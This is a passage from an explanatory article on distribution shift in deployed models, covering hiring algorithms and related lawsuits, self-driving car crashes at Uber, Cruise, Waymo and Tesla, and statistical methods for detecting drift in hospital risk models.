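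The models' hiring rates are estimates, because many of the applicants they selected never had an interview. The researchers weighted those who did to represent those who didn't. If recruiters had interviewed only one in 20 applicants of a kind the model selected, each one interviewed counted as 20. This works only if recruiters weren't using information the researchers lacked to pick the best applicants of each kind.

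They checked this with a natural experiment. The firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much more willing to grant interviews than others. If recruiters could spot hidden talent, the applicants chosen by stricter recruiters should have been hired more often after interviews, but they weren't. Among interviewed applicants, there was almost no relationship between how much recruiters tended to favour an applicant's profile and whether that person got the job.

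The study is good evidence that two models with the same starting data can treat unfamiliar applicants very differently. It is weaker evidence that the standard model underrated Black and Hispanic applicants, because by the firm's own measure its picks did slightly better than the exploring model's. That measure also depends on managers' decisions, which may be biased. The 24.3% figure could also be higher than a live system would produce. In the simulation, the exploring model could learn about its picks only if the firm had interviewed them, so its estimates stayed uncertain and it kept adding bonuses for longer than a live system would.

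Exploration also helps if the link between a résumé and success changes. In an extension to the working paper version, Li and colleagues simulated changes in applicants' hiring potential over time, and the exploring model learned about these changes more effectively. In exchange, the employer gives up some interviews that a purely predictive model would have given to safer candidates. Li and colleagues found no reports of firms using this approach, and industry sources told them that their own tools were standard.

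### Interviews that software transcribes

Vendors have also promoted video interviews as a way to reach new applicants, though a wider pool includes more ways of speaking. In 2018, HireVue's chief executive told Reuters that its product helped employers look beyond their usual recruiting networks, including Ivy League schools.

In a typical automated interview, the applicant records answers to set questions. Speech recognition software transcribes the recording, a language model converts the transcript into numbers that represent its meaning, and another model uses those numbers to score the applicant on the skills the employer wants. An error in the transcript affects every later step. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues in which several speech recognition systems performed ten times worse for deaf and hard-of-hearing people, getting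 half of their words wrong on average. The complaint also cites studies that found significantly worse transcription for speakers with accents and for Black, Latino and Indigenous speakers of English.

If the systems were trained mainly on hearing speakers with common accents, this is covariate shift, since the sounds differ but stand for the same words. A scoring model trained on mostly accurate transcripts would then also be subject to distribution shift, because its input would be garbled text.

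The complaint concerns D.K., a deaf Pawnee woman who speaks with a deaf accent. She had worked for Intuit, the company behind TurboTax, in every tax season since late 2019. Early on, she scored poorly on one measure that used software to check how closely employees followed a script on the phone. She and her manager worked out that the software was misrecognising her words. Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat, and in 2021 promoted her to a job advising a team of about 400 people.

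In 2024 she applied to become a seasonal manager, which required a HireVue interview with about a dozen video questions. She asked for captions typed by a person. Intuit told her that HireVue's software had subtitles, but when she started the interview there was no way to turn them on, so she relied on her web browser's automatic captions. Intuit rejected her that August. She later received feedback by email that she should give more concise answers and "practice active listening".

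The ACLU filed the complaint in March 2025 with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), as Fisher Phillips' *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny* reports. Both companies have denied the allegations.

D.K. lost a promotion that her record suggests she could have earned, but the complaint doesn't show that a speech-recognition error caused it. It contains no transcript or score from the interview. It says that HireVue's system *can* transcribe and score answers automatically, and that D.K. believed the feedback came from the software. The missing captions are a more straightforward problem unrelated to distribution shift, since they would have put her at a disadvantage even if a person had judged every answer. The evidence of a recognition error is much better for the earlier script-checking software, because her manager could compare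 its output with what she had said.

### When applicants' software writes the letter

Applicants can cause a shift themselves. A cover letter tailored to a job posting used to take time to write, so employers could learn something from it about the applicant's interest and ability. A language model can now write such a letter in seconds.

Suppose 20% of applicants are well suited to a job. Before language models, 60% of the well-suited applicants and 15% of the others sent a tailored letter. Afterwards, 90% and 80% do.

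| Per 1,000 applicants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Well suited, tailored letter | 120 | 180 |
| Not well suited, tailored letter | 120 | 640 |
| Chance that a tailored letter comes from a well-suited applicant | 50% | 22% |

This is concept shift. The share of suitable applicants is still 20%, but applicants who send the same letter now have a different chance of being suitable. A model trained on the earlier applications would give a score of 50% to 820 people instead of 240. The 20 suitable applicants who still send a plain letter would rank below 640 unsuitable ones.

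*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found this kind of change on Freelancer, a website where people bid for short-term work, by following the effects of an AI writing tool for six months. Cover letters became less informative about applicants, so employers relied more on signals AI can't easily polish, such as a freelancer's past work on the platform. The study found no evidence that the tool affected wages or the overall rate at which employers and freelancers matched.

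Employers began giving less weight to cover letters within those six months, whereas a fixed model would have kept giving them the same weight until someone retrained it. The study's reassuring averages may also depend on the platform's visible work histories, and its researchers warn that the loss of information could do more harm where employers have no such substitute. Even on Freelancer, giving more weight to past work presumably makes it harder for newcomers to get hired, which a stable overall matching rate wouldn't show. The evidence so far concerns how human employers read letters and doesn't document a hiring model that rejected people because of the change.

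### Mobley v. Workday

The largest US legal challenge to hiring software is a lawsuit against Workday, whose recruiting platform handled more than 356 million applications in 2024. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools disadvantage Black applicants, women, disabled people and people over 40.

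One allegation against Workday is about distribution shift. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) quotes the complaint's claim that the algorithms "are only trained on incumbent employees at a company" and that those employees don't represent the people applying. Workday disputes this. The order let applicants over 40 join the age claim together, but Judge Rita Lin was only deciding whether the allegations were substantial enough to notify them. She did not find that the tools discriminate or that they are trained on current employees.

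Another tool in the case, Candidate Skills Match, may not depend on past hires in the same way. It extracts skills from the job posting and the application, then rates the match from "strong" to "low". It could still wrongly rate people who describe their skills in unfamiliar terms, but that would be a different fault from favoring applicants who resemble an employer's existing workforce.

In June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed, along with a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Workday says that its technology assesses only qualifications and that it tests its products to make sure they don't harm protected groups.

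More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for broader class actions. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the company's arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday's side handed over contain no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

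Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is limited evidence, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will have been rejected by both kinds of employer, even if one kind rejects applicants more often. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of all applicants, by age, for similar jobs with the feature on and off. To establish a shift, the plaintiffs would also need to know what data each tool was trained on and how its scores related to later job performance.

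### What employers disclose and what audits measure

Very little of that information is public. Li and colleagues note that most firms don't reveal how their hiring algorithms work. Even at the firm they studied, they had job performance ratings and promotion records for only a small share of the people hired.

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known attempt to force some disclosure. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor examine it every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The main figure is the impact ratio:

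impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these. The law doesn't require it for age or disability, and sets no minimum ratio. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, but a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller criticised the law's enforcement, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. A Connecticut law that came into effect in October 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim.

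Federal enforcement has moved the other way. The EEOC deleted its guidance on assessing whether hiring algorithms disadvantage protected groups, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the disparate impact theory, which covers neutral-looking practices that harm one group more than others. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports both changes. Mobley's case relies on the same theory, which private plaintiffs can still use.

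In Li and colleagues' simulation, the standard model would have selected about 1.8% of Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews and 6.3% of everyone else. An impact ratio would have revealed this disparity, at 0.29 compared with 0.69 for the recruiters. But the ratio doesn't measure whether people with high scores do better at the job. If the same share of applicants in every group started using language models to write their letters, the scores could lose most of their ability to predict job performance while the impact ratios stayed the same.

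## Self-driving cars in situations they were not prepared for

A self-driving car leaves much better evidence of its mistakes than a hiring model does. It records what its sensors detected, how the software labelled each object and what the software planned to do next. After a crash, investigators can often tell which step went wrong, and whether the software had learned that step from data or was following a rule an engineer wrote.

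Investigators have published detailed accounts of two crashes. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. In 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had hit her.

### From sensors to brakes

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Tempe crash, explains how Uber's system worked. Cruise's cars used broadly the same steps:

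1. Cameras, radar and lidar scan the surroundings. Radar sends out radio waves and lidar sends out laser pulses, and both measure distance by how long the signal takes to return.
2. The software combines the readings into objects and labels each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".
3. It predicts where each object will go, based on the label and the object's earlier positions.
4. If a predicted path crosses the car's own, the software plans a change of speed or direction and sends commands to the brakes and steering.

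An error at one step affects all the later ones. If the software mistakes a person at the side of the road for a stationary object, it will predict that the person won't move, and the car won't brake for them.

Developers usually train neural networks on recorded driving to do the labelling, and Cruise also used one to predict paths. Engineers tend to write rules for other decisions, such as how hard the car may brake or what it does after a collision. Strictly speaking, distribution shift applies only to the learned parts, because only they have training data. But written rules also rely on assumptions about what the car will encounter, and can fail in much the same way when those assumptions are wrong.

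### Operational design domains

The simplest protection against unfamiliar conditions is to keep the car out of them. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads and conditions its developers designed it for. The US Department of Transportation introduced the concept in 2016 and said an ODD should specify speeds, road types, geographic area and environmental conditions such as weather.

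In Tempe, Uber limited testing to routes it had already mapped, with a maximum speed of 45 mph. It excluded highways, heavy rain and snow, but allowed driving at night. The software would engage only on a mapped route, but the operator had to judge whether the weather was suitable.

An ODD limits how much the car's surroundings can differ from those in its training data. But it lists places and conditions, not everything people might do there. Herzberg, for example, died on a dry, lit street on an approved route.

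### Why training data contain so few rare scenes

Individual strange scenes are rare, but there are so many kinds that a fleet of cars meets them fairly often. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, and each occurs once in 10 million miles on average. A fleet will then meet some strange scene about every 10,000 miles. After five million miles, the chance that it has never met one particular kind is

e^(−5/10) = 61%

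About 610 of the 1,000 kinds will therefore be missing from its records, and the fleet will meet one of these about every 16,000 miles. Doubling the records to 10 million miles would still leave about 370 missing.

A neural network may learn very little from a scene that appears only once or twice in its training data. Training reduces the average error over millions of images, and a few seconds of unusual footage hardly affect that average. Developers can stage or simulate rare scenes, but only ones that somebody has thought of.

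A good safety record also leaves the true rate of rare events uncertain. Cruise (2024), a regulatory filing that contains two investigations the company commissioned, says the San Francisco crash was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. By a standard rule of thumb, no events in n miles is compatible with a true rate as high as 3/n. Cruise's record before the crash was therefore compatible with a rate as high as one pedestrian injury every 1.7 million miles.

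### Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road with no crosswalk nearby. Uber's test car, a modified Volvo with one operator in the driver's seat, was approaching at about 44 mph. Its radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
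| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

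The software never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its label for her kept changing. Uber had designed the prediction step to discard an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. Without those positions, the software couldn't calculate her speed or direction, so it usually treated her as stationary. When a label lasted slightly longer, the software predicted that she would move as that kind of object typically does, which for a vehicle or bicycle meant travelling along its lane. It did not predict that she would cross in front of the car until 1.2 seconds before impact, although the sensors had been detecting her for more than four seconds.

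Uber had also not properly designed its system to handle people crossing away from a crosswalk. In one passage, the NTSB says the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. In others, it says the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but didn't assign them the goal of crossing. The software could still predict a crossing from a person's movement if the "pedestrian" label stayed the same for long enough. The second explanation is more detailed and probably more accurate, and it implies that a steady, correct label might have been enough to save her.

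By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could avoid Herzberg only by braking harder than Uber allowed. Uber limited automatic braking to 0.71 g, or 71% of the acceleration due to gravity, and limited how quickly the braking could build up. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked for a false alarm or waited for the operator to take over, but it did not alert the operator when this second began. If the crash was still unavoidable afterwards, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, because it was not allowed to brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

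The one-second delay probably mattered less than the time already lost. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39 if it had started braking immediately, within Uber's limits. The limit on how quickly braking could build up made a bigger difference. Uber later raised that limit fourfold, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph by the same calculation.

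The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

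The operator, who was supposed to be the final safeguard, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators. The previous autumn, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

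Distribution shift explains little of this crash. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed outside crosswalks. In June 2018, the city counted 66 pedestrians in one day on a stretch of about 500 feet near the crash site, though a musical event probably made that day busier than usual. Uber knew that people crossed roads outside crosswalks, trained its operators for such encounters, and relied on them to respond.

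Covariate shift may have contributed to the changing labels, since a person walking beside a bicycle at night is probably rarer in training data than a pedestrian alone or a cyclist riding. But the NTSB's report doesn't describe the training data, and better rules could have made the system tolerate uncertain labels. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version identified Herzberg correctly and began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact.

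### San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside waited at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their findings into a single timeline. In the table, negative times are before the Cruise car hit the woman.

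| Seconds | Cruise car's speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 mph | The woman enters the crosswalk. |
| −5.3 | 13.5 mph | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's. |
| −4.7 | about 15 mph | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops. |
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her. |
| −2.0 | 17.6 mph | The Cruise software stops tracking her continuously. |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
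| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | The software sends commands to brake and steer. |
| 0 | 18.6 mph | The car hits her, and the software records a side impact. |
| 0.23 | – | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops. |
| 1.83 | up to 7.7 mph | It starts to pull over, with the woman underneath. |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good after dragging her about 20 feet. |

Cruise's learned model correctly predicted that the woman would be out of the car's lane before the car arrived. But the car more than doubled its speed while she was still in that lane. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Accelerating was therefore a poor decision even though the prediction was correct.

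The next failure is better evidence of distribution shift. The software predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they would collide. A pedestrian thrown into the car's lane by another vehicle must be very rare in training data. Some Cruise staff thought it unrealistic to expect the software to track a person through such an event, and used the term "insane hypothetical". Exponent found that the car could have avoided her completely if it had started braking as soon as she entered its lane.

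A human driver who reacted only at that moment would also have hit her. She was in the lane for less than one second before the impact, and drivers take about two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, according to research cited by Exponent. However, she was in plain view when the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and Exponent acknowledged that some drivers would have braked or swerved.

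### Why the Cruise car moved again

A human driver would have done much better after the impact. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her and misjudged the car's own position.

These errors mattered because Cruise's software based its response to a collision partly on what the car had hit and where the impact occurred. The software classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over out of traffic instead of making an emergency stop, even though it was already in the lane nearest the kerb. Koopman says a mapping error contributed to the decision to move.

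The car waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona could have assessed the situation, but by the time they connected to the car, it was already pulling over. It stopped early because the woman's body made one wheel spin, which the software classified as a loss of control over the car's movement. The software had still not recognised that someone was underneath. If the car had not stopped early, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

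The rarity of the scene probably explains part of the late braking, but it explains the dragging less well. Part of the car's body blocked the lidar's view of the area of impact, which could also cause trouble in a more ordinary collision with a pedestrian. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't track them. Cruise could have reduced the danger by requiring the car to stay still after any possible collision with a person until a remote operator had checked the cameras. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known that something had hit the car and would not have driven on without investigating.

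The woman survived with severe injuries. The Nissan hit her first, so her injuries can't all be attributed to the Cruise car, but only the Cruise car dragged her. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the crash and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, had begun investigating a week earlier whether Cruise's 950 cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. It closed the investigation in January 2025 (NHTSA, 2025).

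### Waymo and the freeway closures

When a robotaxi company expands to new cities or roads, it deliberately changes the mix of situations its cars encounter. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, tries to limit the risk by expanding in stages, testing first on closed courses and then gradually on public roads. By November 2026 it had expanded to freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

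On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). In another incident, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break, when officers slow or hold back the traffic behind them, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

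On 11 November, the DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways under both its deployment and driverless testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones that had continued despite corrective action and earlier restrictions. Waymo said the incidents on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries. It also stopped using freeways in its other markets while it evaluated its performance. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides because of safety problems.

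Both incidents involved a temporary change to a road's normal rules. A closure can make a lane forbidden while much of the road looks the same as before. During a traffic break, a free lane beside a slow vehicle no longer means that it is safe to pass. If Waymo's software didn't recognise the patrol cars as police, it was relying on a relationship that usually holds but didn't in this case, much like concept shift. If it did recognise them but had no suitable response, the fault was in the planning. The DMV's stated reasons cover what the cars did, not which part of the software failed, so they don't show how far distribution shift was responsible.

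The repeated incursions are harder to excuse as unfamiliar situations. Once its cars had entered one construction zone, Waymo knew about the weakness, and it had already tried to correct it. The incident on Route 101 also illustrates a risk that fleets have and individual drivers don't. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place. (If the closure was badly marked, however, several human drivers might have made that mistake too.)

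The freeway ban in effect narrows Waymo's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its cars are designed to drive. It reliably prevents further errors at freeway roadworks, even if nobody has identified their cause, but it also keeps the cars off ordinary stretches of freeway where they may drive well.

### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) is in far more cars than Waymo's, but a human driver still has to supervise it. Federal regulators are investigating how it performs in poor visibility. The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by the news site Electrek. In these crashes, sun glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the camera images.

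This is a covariate shift if clear images dominate the training data. Training on more foggy images could help with mild cases, but it could not recover details missing from the image, as with the surveillance still in Robert Williams's case.

A different sensor might help more. Tesla announced in May 2021 that it would remove the forward radar from its Model 3 and Model Y cars and rely on cameras. Some of its engineers had reportedly warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. Regulators have demanded records connected to an internal Tesla document about the value of radar, because it might show that the company knew of the problem. If Tesla did know, the crashes would be partly due to a design choice whose risks it understood, not just to conditions it failed to anticipate.

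The regulators are also examining a 2024 change to the alert that tells drivers FSD's performance has degraded. Tesla changed the alert from red to yellow and removed its sound, which could make drivers slower to take over when they most need to.

Nine crashes do not show that FSD is more dangerous in fog than a human driver, who also sees less in fog. Comparing the two would require the number of miles driven with FSD in poor visibility and the human crash rate in the same conditions. The similarity of the nine crashes is not much evidence either, because the investigation is specifically about crashes in poor visibility.

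By July 2026, the case had reached engineering analysis, the last step before regulators either close an investigation or seek a recall. Tesla had until 12 August to answer 24 requests for information or face fines of up to $27,874 a day.

### Waymo's lower injury rate

The best evidence for self-driving cars is their overall crash rate. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, 2026). Such a large difference over that many miles is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size depends on which human drivers count as comparable.

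Crash rates vary between types of road, so a fair comparison has to match the places where the robotaxis drive. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles on city streets and one on freeways, and split their miles equally between the two. Their average is 2.5. A robotaxi fleet that drives 90% of its miles on city streets has two injury crashes per million miles, so it looks 20% safer than human drivers. But if human drivers had the same mix of roads as the fleet, their rate would be

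0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7

The fleet is therefore 46% safer than the matched benchmark. This calculation corrects for covariate shift between the miles people drive and those robotaxis drive. Analysts can make similar adjustments for city, neighbourhood or time of day if they have the data.

Other differences are harder to adjust for. People don't report every minor crash to the police, while robotaxi companies must report crashes to the federal government, so a raw comparison can make human drivers look safer than they are. On the other hand, a company can keep its robotaxis off the road in a snowstorm, which makes them look better if the human benchmark includes crashes in snow. Since the 82% figure is Waymo's own, it would be useful for independent researchers to repeat the analysis with different benchmarks.

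Even if the figure is exactly right, it doesn't rule out serious weaknesses in rare conditions. The rates in this made-up example are injury crashes per million miles:

| | Share of miles | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes | 99.9% | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Rare scenes | 0.1% | 2.0 | 20 |
| All scenes | 100% | 1.00 | 0.17 |

These robotaxis have 83% fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall, but they are ten times as dangerous in rare scenes. If the fleet expanded to roads where rare scenes make up 5% of the miles, the robotaxis' average injury crash rate would rise to 1.14, compared with 1.05 for human drivers. They would lose their safety advantage even though their software had not changed.

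The example and the freeway incidents show a kind of error that an injury rate can miss. Driving into a closure puts any workers there at risk, but it raises the injury rate only if somebody gets hurt. This evidence doesn't show that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers at roadworks.

The average is the better guide to whether Waymo's current service prevents injuries, and it suggests that the service prevents many. Regulators deciding whether the cars should return to freeways would learn more from how many closures the cars encounter and what share they wrongly enter, compared with human drivers at the same closures. Waymo's driving logs should contain much of the data for its own cars, if Waymo can identify the closures its software failed to recognise.

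## Detecting shift before outcomes are known

When a driverless car enters a closed road, its operator can learn of the mistake the same day. Errors in risk scores usually take longer to discover. Confirming a case of sepsis can take days. The US Justice Department has to wait three years to find out whether a PATTERN score was right, and an employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

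A model can cause harm before outcomes are known. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) took a model that predicts whether patients will seek mental-health treatment and tested a monitor that compares its predictions with outcomes. The data changed gradually over 20 steps of about 1.7 days each. When outcomes took a week to arrive, the monitor raised an alarm several steps late. When they took a month or a year, it never raised one. This is unsurprising, because the whole simulation lasted only about a month. But a month's delay can matter in practice, since Michigan's nurses put up with their sepsis alerts for roughly that long in 2020.

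Until outcomes are known, a monitoring system can use only the model's inputs and scores. The simplest approach is to track the typical value of each input. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how Clalit Health Services in Israel did this for a model that helps nurses decide which chronically ill patients to follow up. The monitoring system detected a change in the results of one blood test, LDH. To measure the effect, researchers ran the model on past data with and without a correction. After 18 months, the change would have moved the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one point for about 1%. The shift was real but had little effect on the scores because the model gave LDH little weight.

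### Comparing old patients with new ones

A two-sample test asks whether two groups could plausibly have come from the same population. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for one variable at a time. For every possible value, it compares the share of each group at or below that value, and its statistic is the largest gap:

Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose a hospital compares the sepsis scores of 200 patients from last year with those of 200 patients from this month, and the largest gap is at a score of 4.

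| Score | Old patients at or below it | New patients at or below it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| 4 | 70% | 52% | 18 points |
| 6 | 85% | 73% | 12 points |
| 8 | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

If nothing had changed, a gap of more than about 14 points would occur only 5% of the time, so the test reports a shift. With 50 patients in each group, the threshold would be 27 points, and the test would not report a shift for the same gap. With 20,000 in each group, the threshold would be 1.4 points, and the test would report differences too small to matter.

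Testing many inputs also produces false alarms. A hospital that tested 91 inputs at the 5% level would get four or five each time, on average, even if nothing had changed. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 91 tests and 200 patients in each group, a gap would then have to reach about 20 points to raise an alarm, so the hospital would miss an 18-point gap in one input.

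Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids this by comparing all the inputs at once. It needs a formula for how similar two patients are, and then calculates

MMD² = average similarity among old patients + average similarity among new patients − 2 × average similarity between old and new patients

If the groups come from the same population, the result should be close to zero. The test shuffles patients between the groups many times and repeats the calculation to estimate how large the result could be by chance.

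A third option is to train a classifier to tell old data from new. The hospital labels last year's patients 0 and this month's patients 1, trains the classifier on half of each group and tests it on the rest. If the groups are alike, the classifier does no better than chance. With 200 test patients, it would get 115 or more right by chance only about 2% of the time, so a score that high is good evidence of a shift. The classifier also identifies the patients who look most unlike the old ones, so staff can start by reviewing those cases. The main disadvantage is that the hospital needs enough new patients to train the classifier.

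### From altered images to hospital records

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these methods in *Failing Loudly*, and later work usually starts from their comparison. They used two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs of objects such as cars and birds. They altered the test images, for example by adding noise or removing some examples of one class, and measured how many images each method needed to detect the change.

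Comparing the outputs of an image classifier worked best overall, ahead of comparing the raw images, probably because a classifier reduces thousands of pixels to a few numbers that matter for its task, which leaves fewer things to test. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that this method will miss some shifts, because very different images can produce the same output. To find out whether a shift does damage, they suggest having a person label the images that look most clearly new and checking the model's accuracy on those.

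Researchers have since tried the same tools on real changes in hospitals. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They trained a model to predict death in hospital within two weeks, then applied MMD to its scores. This combination had done best on artificial shifts.

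| Change | Did the test detect a shift? |
|---|---|
| Patients younger than 65 | Yes, and more strongly for younger groups |
| Men compared with women | No |
| Patients admitted from nursing homes or acute care | Yes |
| Change in the number of BNP (heart failure) tests at one hospital | Yes |
| Change in the number of D-dimer (blood clot) tests at the same hospital | Yes |
| More sensitive troponin (heart damage) test at two hospitals | No |
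| COVID-19 period as a whole | No |
| April 2020, using a moving 14-day window | Yes |

Some of the detected shifts were harmful. After each of the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing, the model became worse at ranking patients with respiratory disease, and its AUROC fell by about 0.12. Models transferred from academic hospitals to community hospitals, but not the other way.

The COVID-19 result depended heavily on the time window. Averaging over the whole period hid a shift that was visible in April 2020, during Ontario's first wave and lockdown. The troponin result is harder to interpret because the new test changed an input, but the monitor tracked only scores, which may have barely moved. The researchers also knew beforehand that most of these changes had happened, which is easier than watching for unknown ones.

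Few hospitals seem to run such monitors routinely. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study from September 2026, lists many proposals, including some that combine the image, the scanner's settings and the model's output into a single measure of drift. But it found only a few reports of monitors in use.

### Estimating a new base rate from the alerts

Under a pure label shift, the share of patients a model flags can reveal the new base rate before anyone knows a single outcome. Take a sepsis model with 60% sensitivity and 94% specificity. If the base rate is π,

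share flagged = 0.60 × π + 0.06 × (1 − π)

If the model flags 7.1% of patients at a new hospital, solving for π gives about 2%. The hospital can then correct the scores with Bayes' rule.

The calculation gives a badly wrong estimate if the assumption is false. Suppose a virus gives many patients a fever, and the share of patients flagged rises to 20%. The formula then gives a sepsis base rate of 26%, even if bacterial sepsis is no more common than before.

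More elaborate methods have had some success. *Unsupervised Detection and Correction of Model Calibration Shift at Test-Time* (2023) used data on 545,089 emergency patients from three American health systems to test a method for keeping a sepsis model's PPV at 20% in new hospitals without using their outcomes. The method raised the PPV from 12.9% to 18.0% at one outside health system and from 13.4% to 23.1% at the other. That is a useful improvement, though a hospital would still need outcomes to know that the method had worked.

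### Models that agree on old patients and disagree on new ones

Two-sample tests detect differences between the training data and new data, whether or not those differences make the model less accurate. Disagreement tests try to detect only the harmful differences. Suppose a hospital trained a model on patients under 52. Many other models might fit those patients equally well but give conflicting predictions for a patient of 85. The hospital then couldn't tell from its training data which prediction was right, so it would have less reason to trust its own model's prediction for that patient.

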